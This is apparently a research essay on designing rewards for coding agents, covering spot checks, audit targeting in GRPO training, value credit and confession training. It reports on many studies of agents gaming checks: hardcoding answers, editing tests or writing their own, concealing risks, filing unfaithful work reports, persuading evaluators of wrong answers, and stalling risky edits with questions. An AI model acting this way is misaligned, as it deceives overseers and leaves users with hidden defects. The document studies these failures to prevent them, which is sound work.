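An agent rewarded for reviewers' scores may learn to make its work look good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) demonstrates this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people approve of. When the reward was an imperfect guide to correctness, the models learned to persuade evaluators even when their answers were wrong.

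For comparison, the researchers trained a model that was rewarded only when its programs passed every unit test. Correctness improved, and mistaken approvals rose much less than under the imperfect reward. The evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether the programs were correct. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, and that it's risky to treat approval as a substitute for correctness.

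Evidence from current practice is mixed. For each of the three agents that Qi and colleagues compared, the descriptions of merged and rejected fixes were similar in length, hype and use of numerical claims, so more enthusiastic descriptions don't seem to have swayed maintainers. But the descriptions were often wrong. The researchers ran 23 rejected fixes that reported a measurement and confirmed the claimed improvement in only six, although they had to construct the workload for most of these tests. In one case, the code did not contain the change that the agent described.

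Searches found no later experiment that trained a coding agent on reviewers' scores and measured how often it fooled them. It is plausible that agents would learn to fool reviewers, but nobody knows how large this danger is for current agents. A team can watch for it by auditing some of the spot-checked changes in depth. If spot-check scores rise while audits find as many defects as before, the agent has probably become better at persuading reviewers. Reviewers should also read the request and the code before the agent's description of the change, so that the description doesn't shape their first impression.

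### Reviewers may pass work too easily

Reviewers may also approve bad work because it serves their own interests. A developer who wants a feature released gains little from finding fault with it, and a reviewer who depends on a product team's goodwill may not want to give that team's agent a low rating.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested a remedy for a similar conflict of interest. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher.

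For some of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool (3ie, 2019). Independent agencies rechecked a random selection of the reports, and in the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, far fewer plants received false reports of compliance, and the plants reduced their pollution.

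The experiment is strong evidence that how an organisation assigns, pays and rechecks its inspectors affects both their honesty and the behaviour of those they inspect. It changed several things together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. The auditors also measured a physical quantity that others could remeasure, whereas the value of a code change is partly a matter of opinion.

In a spot-check scheme, someone outside the product team can randomly assign reviewers who know the code. Reviewers get the same time and pay whatever they decide, and a second reading serves as a check on the first. A bonus could depend on how many planted defects a reviewer finds, with a deduction for false alarms to discourage objecting to everything. Value scores can't be checked against a known answer in this way, so the best available check is whether reviewers agree.

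### What spot checks do to the incentive

In the running example, suppose reviewers check 20% of changes and find 40% of the defects in them. A spot check then catches 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of all defects. Adding this to users' reports raises the chance of finding a defect from 0.5 to 0.54 in the open change and from 0.1 to 0.172 in the concealed one. The rewards are

open: 1 − 5 × 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.46

concealed: 1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.172 = 0.74

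Spot checks reduce the advantage of concealment from 0.35 to 0.28. Even if reviewers checked every change, concealment would still earn slightly more, at 0.31 against 0.30. To remove the 0.28 advantage, an extra penalty for each concealed defect that reviewers find would have to be nearly 12, because they would find a defect in only 2.4% of concealed changes.

The disclosure score is more useful because a reviewer can notice that the agent has left out a risk without finding a defect. If a change depends on an outside service and its description doesn't mention outages, the reviewer can see the omission even when the error handler works. Suppose reviewers check 20% of changes, flag a missing risk in 40% of the concealed changes they check, and wrongly flag 10% of the open ones. The penalty then falls on 8% of all concealed changes and 2% of all open ones, so a penalty above 4.7 gives the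 agent a higher expected reward for openness than for concealment.

| Spot checks (40% detection) | Risky, done openly | Risky, concealed | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 20% of changes | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| All changes | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 20%, with a penalty of 5 for undisclosed risk | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The margin in the last row is thin. If reviewers wrongly flagged more than about 12% of open changes, concealment would again earn more. Combining spot checks with the earlier deep audits of 30% of changes widens the margin, because the disclosure penalty then has to exceed only about 1.6. This assumes the two checks find defects independently.

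A penalty for undisclosed risk could also teach the agent to attach a long list of generic warnings to every change. Reviewers should therefore give credit only for specific risks that would help a maintainer decide what to test, such as "refunds fail if the provider is down".

The safe change still earns the most throughout, because none of these calculations uses the value score.

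## The case for paying for valuable work and tolerating honest failure

Audits, tests, usage weights and spot checks affect the penalty for a defect, but a merge earns a reward of 1 whether the agent corrects a spelling mistake or moves the shop's refunds to a new payment provider. The agent therefore does best by correcting spelling. The remaining remedy is to reward important work more and to penalise it less when it fails despite honest effort.

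### Paying only for what is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity and writing skills, which the tests didn't measure.

The economists' model shows when the critics are right. In one version, a builder renovating a house divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and taking care over details, which she can't. She pays him a fixed sum plus α times his measured performance, and the job is worthless to her without some care. If α is above zero, only attention to speed raises his pay, so he takes no care over details. If α is zero, he has no reason to favour either and will divide his attention as she asks. The best contract is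 therefore a fixed wage, assuming he will do a fair amount of work without a bonus.

A coding agent is measured on whether its record is clean, but not on the value of its work. Holmstrom and Milgrom give two ways to encourage a neglected task: reward it directly, or weaken the rewards for whatever competes with it. Weakening the defect penalty doesn't help, because the safe change still earns more under any positive penalty. With no penalty, every merge would earn 1, so training would not favor good changes over bad ones. The team therefore has to measure value somehow and reward it directly.

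Another option in their model is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A team could train one agent on routine fixes with the full defect penalty, and have people judge a second agent's work on migrations.

### Why exploration needs room to fail

Valuable work often means trying something that may fail. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asks how to pay someone to do that. His model has two rounds, and in each the worker can use a familiar method, try a new one or do nothing useful.

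Suppose the familiar method works half the time, while the new one has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working. Using the familiar method twice produces 1 success on average. Trying the new one first, then repeating it if it works or switching back if it fails, averages 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 successes. The employer gains from the experiment even though the new method is less likely to succeed in the first round.

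Paying for success in the first round would encourage the worker to use the familiar method, so the cheapest contract that gets him to explore pays nothing for early success. It pays for success in the second round, including after an early failure. If the new method is especially likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for that failure. But a worker who does nothing also fails, so the contract must still pay for success in the second round.

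Manso also shows that a series of separate one-round contracts can't match this arrangement and sometimes can't induce exploration at all. A reward that scores each merged change on its own resembles such a series.

Manso assumes that a worker remembers what he learned from failing, but a coding agent may start each task with no memory of the last one. Tolerance is therefore most useful within a task. The agent can try a design on a branch and discard it without penalty if it fails, because the team scores only the version the agent submits. A failed task still deserves some credit if it leaves behind a useful test or an explanation of why the design didn't work.

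### The lemonade-stand experiment

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in laboratory experiments with 379 people. In the main experiment, each player ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price and recipe. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but a player who moved there had to make large changes to the recipe or price just to match the profit from the old manager's strategy.

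The researchers randomly assigned players to receive a fixed wage, half of all their profits, or half of their profits from the last ten rounds only.

| Pay scheme | At the school in the final round | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 102 |
| Share of all profits | 40% | 96 |
| Share of later profits only | 80% | 111 |

Players paid a share of all profits mostly refined the old manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored more but put in less effort, spending 24 seconds on each decision compared with about 30 in the other groups. The third group was free to fail early and had a reason to learn from it.

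Two more groups were paid like the third group, but their game would end after ten rounds if their early profits were too low. Among players who avoided dismissal, only 45% finished at the school. The share rose to 65% when dismissal was compensated, although the difference was not statistically significant once the dismissed players were included.

This is good evidence that the timing of rewards changes how willing people are to explore. But the players knew the rules in advance and could plan around them, whereas a model in training responds only to the scores it receives. The experiment therefore suggests how to structure the reward, but we can't use it to predict how much that would affect a coding agent.

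### Credit for valuable work

The simplest adjustment is to scale the credit for a merge to the value of the task. In the running example, suppose the valuable but risky change earns a credit of 2, and a traced defect still carries a penalty of 5.

| Change | Credit | Expected penalty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Risky, done openly | 2 | 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 1.50 |
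| Risky, concealed | 2 | 5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.15 | 1.85 |

The agent now has a reason to take on the risky job, but it still earns the most credit by concealing the risk. It gets the extra credit whether or not it conceals the risk, so the gap between the two options stays at 0.35. Users could end up worse off than when the agent avoided the work, since a concealed change leaves an average of 0.27 unfound defects, compared with none for the safe change.

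A smaller credit can be worse than none. With any credit between 1.15 and 1.50, the concealed change earns more than the safe one but the open change earns less, so the agent would take on valuable work only if it concealed the risk.

The penalty must not grow with the credit. *RewardMap* (2025), a training method for visual reasoning, multiplies the whole reward by a difficulty weight. Doubling the whole reward here would also double the penalty, so the open change would earn 1.00, no more than the safe one. Cancelling the credit when someone traces a defect would favor concealment. The agent would then lose more when a defect is discovered, so the open change would earn 1.30 and the concealed one 1.79.

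Difficulty is easier to measure than value. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) runs three other models on each programming task and gives more weight to the tests they tend to fail. The agent in training can't inflate this measure, but a difficult task may have little value. It may also be too hard to learn from. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) compared ways of choosing practice tasks for a coding agent and found that rewarding difficulty alone did worst, 3 points below the method it recommends, because the agent failed nearly impossible tasks every time and learned nothing from them.

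An agent can inflate value scores by describing a trivial change as important, as Copilot did when it overstated the gains from its performance fixes. If agents got the double credit for more than half of all safe changes this way, the safe change would again earn more than the open risky one. The person requesting the work should therefore set its value before the agent starts. People may overrate their own requests too, so a team could give each person a fixed number of points a month to divide among their requests. Giving credit for each request, rather than for each pull request, also keeps agents from gaining by splitting a job into pieces.

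### Refusals

Composer's habit of asking questions to put off risky edits shows why some refusals need a penalty. But an agent should refuse some jobs, and penalising every refusal would push it to attempt them.

Suppose a change is so fragile that an attempt would contain a defect 80% of the time, and users would expose half of those defects. With a credit of 2 for the change and a penalty of 5 for an exposed defect, an attempt earns 2 − 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0 on average. The team deducts 1 for any refusal that reviewers consider unjustified, and reviewers wrongly reject one sound refusal in five. A sound refusal then earns −0.20 on average, so the agent does better by attempting the change. If the team also awards 0.5 for each refusal that reviewers accept, a sound refusal earns 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 on average. An unjustified refusal still loses 0.70 on average if reviewers wrongly accept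 one in five.

A refusal is easier to judge if the agent has to say what is wrong with the task. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine hard programming problems with faulty tests. Without special instructions, the models cheated in 23.6% of attempts by hardcoding answers or editing the tests. A tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority reduced this to 15.0%, and combining the tool with a written policy against cheating reduced it to 5.3%.

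The models did not appear to use reports as an excuse to give up. They solved 52.5% of the problems with the tool and policy and 50.6% without them, and the model that reported most often worked longer when it made a report. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show whether agents would start inventing faults if reports earned a reward. According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed a similar incentive, in which graders reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

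### Several attempts at the same task

A fairer way to score hard work is to compare it with other attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. The difficulty of the refund migration lowers the whole group's average score, so it doesn't count against any one attempt.

The value credit is still needed, because one of the attempts may be a refusal. Suppose an agent tries the migration four times. Two attempts are clean, one has a traced defect and one is a refusal that scores 0. With a credit of 1, the scores are 1, 1, −4 and 0, which average −0.5. The refusal is above average, so training reinforces it. With a credit of 2, the scores are 2, 2, −3 and 0, which average 0.25. The refusal is now below average, so training makes it less likely.

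In deployment, though, each task usually gets one attempt. The shop can merge only one of the four versions of the migration. The other three never reach customers, so nobody can find out whether they would have led to a revert or a bug report. Merging them one after another wouldn't give a fair comparison either, because each would start from different code.

A team could instead replay old tasks in a sandbox, score several attempts at each with hidden tests and audits, and keep the delayed penalty for merged work. Even then, the attempts at a hard task will often all fail. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) points out that if attempts are scored only as pass or fail, the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt has the same result. With eight attempts, this happens 43% of the time at a 10% pass rate and 66% of the time at a 5% pass rate. Partial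 credit helps because failed attempts can then have different scores.

Another possibility is to compare each merged change with past changes of similar estimated difficulty. This works even when each task is attempted only once, but it favours tasks that look harder than they are.

### A lower penalty for disclosed risks

Even with value credit, concealment still scores 0.35 higher. One way to close that gap is to reduce the penalty for a defect if the agent warned about the risk before the merge. Like the compensation payment in the lemonade-stand experiment, this reduces the loss from an honest failure without rewarding it.

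If the penalty for a disclosed defect is 1 instead of 5, the open change earns 2 − 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.90, compared with 1.85 for the concealed change. The open change earns more as long as that penalty is below 1.5. However, testers who read a warning know where to look, so they will probably find more of the open change's defects. If they found all of them, the penalty would have to be below 0.75.

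The discount is useful only if the agent reports risks accurately, and agents often don't. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported fixing a database's setup even though its code discarded every command meant to create the tables. The paper notes that current rewards may favour completed work, while honest reporting is harder to measure.

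Asking coding agents for a report is sometimes enough to make them disclose cheating. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude models programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, and recorded 55 cheats. When asked for a final report, the models disclosed all 55. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which were responsible for 52 of the cheats, had mentioned none of them before being asked. The tasks were short and the models faced no penalty for disclosure, so adding one might change the result. The finding is still a good reason to require a statement of risks with every change.

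### Training models to report their own faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a model for admitting faults. After GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, researchers asked it for a confession listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it had followed each one, and any doubts. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault could not lower the reward for the original answer.

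In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of faults it failed to admit is higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those where it followed instructions.

In another test, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit it, and its answers became less accurate while their scores rose. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more honest, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures. OpenAI attributes this to a truthful account usually being easier to produce than a convincing false one.

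Honesty can also carry over from much simpler training that uses examples rather than a reward. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples, half of which showed it admitting to a wrong answer on a school-level question. They then gave the model hidden objectives, told it to keep them secret, and questioned it. The original model always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and made false admissions at most 1% of the time.

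OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Most of the faults its model failed to admit came from confusion, and a coding agent can't report a defect it hasn't noticed. Confessions are more promising for deliberate shortcuts. In 454 of the 467 episodes of cheating in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the agents recognised in their reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification.

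Applying the full penalty to confessed defects would discourage confession. An agent that has concealed a defect faces a 10% chance of a penalty of 5, or 0.5 on average, so it gains by confessing only if the penalty for confessing is below 0.5. But with a penalty that low, concealing a risk and confessing later would earn at least 1.85, almost as much as warning about it at the start. It is better to keep confessions out of the reward for the code, as OpenAI did, and reduce the penalty only for warnings made before the merge.

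### Disclaimers and carelessness

If disclosed defects carry a smaller penalty, an agent has a reason to attach a warning to everything and less reason to be careful. The table adds a careless version of the open change, which has a defect 40% of the time instead of 20%.

| Risky change, with a credit of 2 | All defects cost 5 | Disclosed defects cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Open and careful | 1.50 | 1.90 |
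| Open but careless | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Concealed, no warning | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Concealed, with a general disclaimer that earns the discount | 1.85 | 1.97 |

If a general disclaimer earns the discount, concealment again becomes the agent's best strategy. As in spot checks, only specific warnings should count, and here the warning must name the failure that later occurs. Limiting the number of warnings per change would stop the agent from listing every possible failure.

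None of the experiments above trained a coding agent with such a discount, so nobody knows how quickly its warnings would become routine. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* describes a worrying case in which an agent had been led to expect an auditor but still edited a faulty test. It justified the edit by reasoning that a human auditor should understand the reason for it.

Carelessness is harder to deal with because the discount cuts the penalty for careless work from 0.50 to 0.10, which a small reward for speed could easily outweigh. A sensible rule is to reserve the discount for risks the agent could not reasonably have tested. If the payment provider offers no way to simulate a partial refund, a warning is the best the agent can do. But if a five-minute test would have exposed the bug, the agent should receive the full penalty even if it gave a warning.

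Tolerance also has to depend on the chance of success. In a second experiment, Ederer and Manso had 30 people choose between a mountain that yielded gold half the time and an unexplored one that yielded gold either always or never. When the unexplored mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, paying players only for later success gave an employer an expected profit of 91, compared with 87 for paying them a share of all the gold. When the chance was 5%, paying only for later success was less profitable, at 59 compared with 76. Most players then did nothing in the first round, because they weren't paid for early work and exploring was unlikely to earn them anything later. Lower penalties are therefore best kept for jobs that are valuable and reasonably likely to succeed.

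## Does a penalty on a sample of the work change what an agent learns?

The calculations so far assume that an agent ends up doing whatever earns the most on average, even if most of its changes aren't audited. People may behave this way because they weigh the odds, as Becker's offender does and Olken's village officials seem to have done.

A model's weights change only in response to the scores its attempts receive. If examiners audit three of every ten concealed changes, the other seven earn the full reward, and training makes the behaviour that produced them more likely. A sceptic can conclude that a sampled penalty won't work, because training rewards concealment more often than it penalises it. The opposing view is that a few penalties can outweigh many rewards if each has a large enough effect.

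Two papers from autumn 2026 tested on small models whether penalizing a sample of the work changes what an agent learns. In both, every attempt went through a weak check, which takes few resources to run but is easy to game, and only some also went through a more reliable strong check. Below, a cheat is any attempt that passes the weak check but would fail the strong one, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

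### How group-relative training compares attempts

Both papers used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method that compares each attempt at a task with the average of its group. The comparison gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero has no effect. Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

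An attempt therefore only needs to be better than the others in its group, so the effect of a cheat depends on the group. Suppose some attempts in a group of 16 pass by cheating and all the others fail. If only one cheats, its advantage is 3.75. If four cheat, each has an advantage of 1.68, and if twelve cheat, 0.56. If all 16 cheat, they get the same reward and the agent learns nothing from them. Training thus reinforces a cheat most when few other attempts pass, which tends to happen on hard tasks.

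### What a caught cheat should score

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which attempts to audit and what to do with the cheats an audit finds. One experiment used programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site. An attempt earned *a* = 3.5 if it passed the weak check and *b* = 0.5 if it compiled but failed that check.

The obvious score for a caught cheat is 0.5, the same as for any other failure. The alternative is what Li and colleagues call the reflected penalty, 2*b* − *a*. Here it is 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5, which is as far below the failing score as a pass is above it. The table shows the advantages, before dividing by the standard deviation, when the strong check examines every pass in a group.

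| Group of 16 attempts | Score for each cheat | Advantage of cheats | Advantage of correct attempts | Advantage of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cheats, 12 failures | 3.5 (no audit) | +2.25 | – | −0.75 |
| 4 cheats, 12 failures | 0.5 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 cheats, 12 failures | −2.5 | −2.25 | – | +0.75 |
| 4 cheats, 4 correct, 8 failures | 3.5 (no audit) | +1.50 | +1.50 | −1.50 |
| 4 cheats, 4 correct, 8 failures | 0.5 | −0.75 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
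| 4 cheats, 4 correct, 8 failures | −2.5 | −3.00 | +3.00 | 0 |

When the group contains correct attempts, a score of 0.5 for the cheats is enough to make training discourage cheating, because the correct attempts score higher. When every pass is a cheat, a score of 0.5 gives the cheats the same reward as the honest failures. All 16 attempts are then equal, so the audit removes the push towards cheating but doesn't create one against it. The reflected penalty replaces that push with an equally strong one against cheating.

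This matters a great deal when examiners audit only a sample. In the group with no correct attempts, a caught cheat that scores 0.5 has an advantage of 0, while an uncaught one has +2.25. The average is positive at any audit rate below 100%, so the sceptic is right about this score. With the reflected penalty, if examiners audit the group with probability *p*, the average is

2.25 × (1 − *p*) − 2.25 × *p* = 2.25 × (1 − 2*p*)

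which is negative only if *p* is above one half. Without the division, a harsher penalty can make up for a lower rate. At an audit rate of one third, any score below −5.5 makes cheating earn less on average than failing, just as the deterrence condition implies. Li and colleagues prove that, without the division, the expected update depends only on each cheat's chance of an audit multiplied by the change in its reward.

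With the division, the size of the penalty hardly matters in such a group, so examiners who audit whole groups at random have to audit more than half of the groups like it.

The running example's penalty is harsh enough to pass the first test. If a rejected change scores 0 and a merged one scores 1, a merged change with a traced defect scores 1 − 5 = −4, which is below the reflected penalty of −1. Deciding which changes to audit is harder.

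### Auditing where cheating gains most

A cheat gains most when few other attempts in its group pass, so Li and colleagues propose auditing the groups in order, from the fewest passes on the weak check to the most. They audit every pass in each group before moving to the next, until the budget runs out. Each label (one verdict from the strong check) has a larger effect in groups with few passes. One label turns an advantage of 3.75 into −3.75 in a group with a single cheat, while it takes twelve labels to reverse the twelve advantages of 0.56 in a group with twelve cheats.

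The experiments used two settings where models had learned to cheat. In the LeetCode setting, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, could define its own test function, and the grader would run that function instead of the real tests. The strong check ran the real tests. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target. It wrote both a solution file and a test, and could cheat by changing the target in the solution file to whatever its expression produced. The strong check compared the expression with the original numbers and target.

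The 40-step training runs started from versions of the models that cheated in about a quarter of attempts. The main comparisons had three runs each. The table shows the share of cheats in the last ten steps of the LeetCode runs.

| What the strong check examined | Score for a caught cheat | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 53% |
| A third of passes, lowest-pass groups first | −2.5 | 0–0.2% |
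| A third of passes, groups in random order | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| A third of passes, single attempts at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| The 8 lowest-pass groups at each step | 0.5 | 46% |
| The 8 lowest-pass groups at each step | −2.5 | 0.04% |
| Every pass | 0.5 | 1–21% |
| Every pass | −2.5 | 0% |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first eliminated cheating within about ten steps, while auditing in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, had little or no effect. The targeted audits also used about half as many labels. The audit budget was a fraction of the passes, so the number of audits fell as cheats disappeared. In the single Countdown-Code run with random order, the model cheated in 50% of late attempts, compared with 0.08% under targeted audits.

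Even when the strong check examined every pass, an ordinary failing score left some cheating in all three later runs, and in one of them a fifth of attempts still involved cheating. A team that audits merged changes and only cancels the reward for a bad one could see the same result.

Random audits can suppress cheating under other conditions. Li and colleagues audited 40% of passes independently and lowered the score for a caught cheat to −11.5. Cheating disappeared in one run but climbed back to 13.7% in another.

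### Habits that survive in correct work

The strong check in the LeetCode setting penalised wrong answers but did not penalise defining a test function, so an attempt could define its own tests, solve the problem and still earn the full 3.5. In the runs with random group order, 84–95% of late attempts defined their own tests, including nearly all the correct ones.

The habit was hard to detect from the cheating rate on easy problems. On problems that Li and colleagues kept out of training, models from the random-order runs defined their own tests in 99% of attempts at the easiest third and 94% of attempts at the hardest third. The recorded cheating rates were 2% and 32%, because an attempt counts as cheating only if its answer is also wrong.

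Concealment in merged code could persist for the same reason. In the running example, 70% of concealed changes have no defect. An agent that routinely suppresses errors would get full credit for those changes, even if examiners audited every one for defects, and training would reinforce the suppression. The defect rate on easy tasks would also be weak evidence of what the agent does on hard ones.

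Under targeted audits, at most 0.4% of attempts defined their own tests by the end, because the penalties for wrong answers fell on that behaviour often enough to remove the habit. In real code, penalising suppressed errors and undisclosed risks directly, whether or not they cause a defect, would more dependably remove such habits.

The LeetCode model solved about as many new problems after targeted audits as after random ones, so suppressing cheats did not make it better at programming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on leaky test suites with training on hardened ones and similarly found that hardening the tests removed the inflated scores but added little capability. In Countdown-Code, however, accuracy on new problems was 5.3 percentage points higher after targeted audits than after random ones, though only one run compared them.

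### How small the sample can be

With a budget of 20% of passes, targeted audits almost eliminated cheating in both LeetCode runs. With a budget of 10%, the model cheated in 40% and 45% of late attempts in the two runs. Examiners still audited the best groups, but there were too few of these groups to outweigh the cheats that training reinforced elsewhere.

A harsher penalty did not solve this. With a budget of 10% and a score of −11.5 for a caught cheat, cheating fell to 2% around the middle of the run. It then rose to 10% by the end, and to 45% within ten steps when training continued. Keeping the original penalty and multiplying the audits' effect on the advantages by 3.1, after the division by the standard deviation, reduced cheating to 0.04%, but this was tried in only one run.

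There is no reason to expect the threshold for merged code to be 20%, because it depends on how common cheats are, where they occur and how strongly the audits count. But a team can estimate before training whether it will, on balance, encourage or discourage cheating. Li and colleagues took the starting model's attempts at about 1,000 problems, applied an audit scheme to them, and added up the advantages of the cheats. They predicted that cheating would fall below 2% of attempts if the total was negative and stay at 10% or more if it was positive.

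This prediction was right for 33 of 39 training runs. Li and colleagues recorded it for 16 of those runs before training began, and it was right for 13 of the 16. The other three ended between the two thresholds, nearer to the predicted one.

The total is less useful for choosing between schemes that both look good. One scheme had a more negative total than the targeted audits, but in a trial that started from a later and more difficult point, it left the model cheating in 48% of late attempts, compared with 31% under the audits. Li and colleagues also didn't compare their predictions with those of a simpler rule. Still, the results support the view that a sampled penalty can change what a model learns. Uncaught cheats do get reinforced, as the sceptic objects, so the penalty works only if it outweighs that reinforcement.

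### The cost of correcting for the sampling rate

Instead of targeting audits, a team could audit at random and use inverse-propensity weighting to make up for the cheats it missed. In Countdown-Code, a pass scored 1.2, the reflected penalty was −0.8, and the audit rate was 28%. A caught cheat therefore scored −5.94, so that cheats averaged the reflected penalty across caught and missed cases (0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 = −0.8).

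Dividing by the standard deviation undoes much of this correction. Suppose the audit catches one cheat in a group of eight with four cheats and four honest failures. That cheat has an advantage of −2.42, close to the lowest possible value for a group of that size. The three uncaught cheats have +0.59 each, and the honest failures have only +0.17 each. With this division, the model still cheated in 19% of late attempts.

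Without it, the weighting worked as intended and cheating fell below 1% in all three runs. But the models solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with targeted audits on about the same budget. Some of their answers ran too long and were cut off, but letting the models finish those answers barely changed the gap.

According to Li and colleagues, *Audit the group, not the patch* (2026), a blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, studies recorded attempts by coding agents at software tasks, without training a model. It corrects the advantages rather than the rewards. Examiners audit whole groups at random. For each audited group, they calculate how much a full audit changes each advantage and divide that change by the group's chance of being audited. If the chance is 28%, the change is multiplied by about 3.6. On average, the corrected advantages match those from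 auditing every group, even when the advantage calculation divides by the standard deviation.

Sakib and colleagues measured how noisy such estimates are, and favoured groups with more passes because that reduces the noise. Li and colleagues favoured groups with fewer passes because cheats gain more in those groups. Of the two teams, only Li and colleagues tested their preference by training models.

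When Li and colleagues trained Countdown-Code models with the group correction, cheating fell to between 0.35% and 2.19%. Accuracy on new problems was again lower than with targeted audits, by 8.0 to 11.5 points. A full audit with no sampling gave accuracy within about two points of the targeted audits, which used 28% as many labels. The group correction is designed to produce the same average update as the full audit, so the accuracy loss must come from the randomness of the sample. Choosing audit probabilities according to the number of passes recovered most of the loss in one run, but finding good probabilities took 5,250 strong checks on top of the 1,498 used in training.

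Weighting penalties for merged code carries a serious risk, because the penalties may stop concealment on average and still make the agent a worse programmer. The weights in Countdown-Code were about 3.6, whereas the running example uses a weight of 10 for concealed defects, with a penalty of 50 on 3% of changes.

Random audits remain the best way to measure how an agent is doing. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) combines them with a model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts that 50 of 1,000 changes are defective. Examiners audit a random 100 and find 9 defects where the model predicted 5. Because the sample is a tenth of the changes, the 4 extra defects scale up to 40, and the estimate rises from 50 to 90. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the audit probabilities are known. A team could use a small random sample to measure the agent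 and spend the rest of its budget on the audits that most change the agent's behaviour.

### What the weak check's own record can't reveal

A cheaper idea is to skip the strong check and look for signs of cheating in the training record. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this can't work in general. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on automatic checks.)

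The proof compares two imaginary cases with the same tests, starting model and random choices. In the first, every answer that passes is correct. In the second, some passing answers are wrong in ways the tests don't cover. Both models receive the same first task and write the same answer, which gets the same test result, so training updates them identically. Every later step matches for the same reason, which makes the two records identical. An alarm based only on the record must go off in both cases or in neither, so it either raises a false alarm in the first case or misses the errors in the second.

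Knowing that errors exist doesn't help to find or reduce them. Suppose the shop's tests accept code that handles an outage by either stopping the sale or using a stored exchange rate. Training could make the stored rate less common, but this removes errors only if the request ruled out stored rates, and it removes correct work if the request asked for them. Moya and colleagues prove that no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers.

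The proof shows that collecting more results from the same tests, or analysing them more cleverly, cannot replace an independent source of evidence. It doesn't rule out monitors that use other knowledge. A reviewer who reads the request can tell the two cases apart, and so can a user whose payment fails.

Audits provide that evidence, and Moya and colleagues tested how many a model needs. They gave Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, rules for replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits. An answer was correct only if all 12 resulting digits were right, but the weak check covered only the last two. Each task included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could easily cheat by copying the hint.

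At the start, the model passed the weak check in 69.5% of attempts and was correct in 30.5%. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, it passed in 99.4% and was correct in 2.2%. With random audits of a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct, compared with 97.2% when the strong check examined all of them. Random auditing took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing.

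These audits were random, but random audits of a third of passes failed in LeetCode. The difference is probably in how the audits affected training. Moya and colleagues left the rewards unchanged and used the audited cheats to estimate which adjustment to the weights would make cheating less likely. They removed the part of that adjustment that would also change how often the model passed, scaled the rest to be at least as large as the ordinary update, and added it to that update. Because of this scaling, fewer audits made the correction's direction less certain but did not make it smaller.

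The method has not yet proved reliable elsewhere. When Li and colleagues tried it in Countdown-Code, where training changed all of the model's weights, the original version ruined the model in one step. They had to adapt it, which removed its theoretical guarantees, and cheating rose to 65%. The digit task was also unusually favourable, because it had one known way to cheat and the model had already practised correct solutions.

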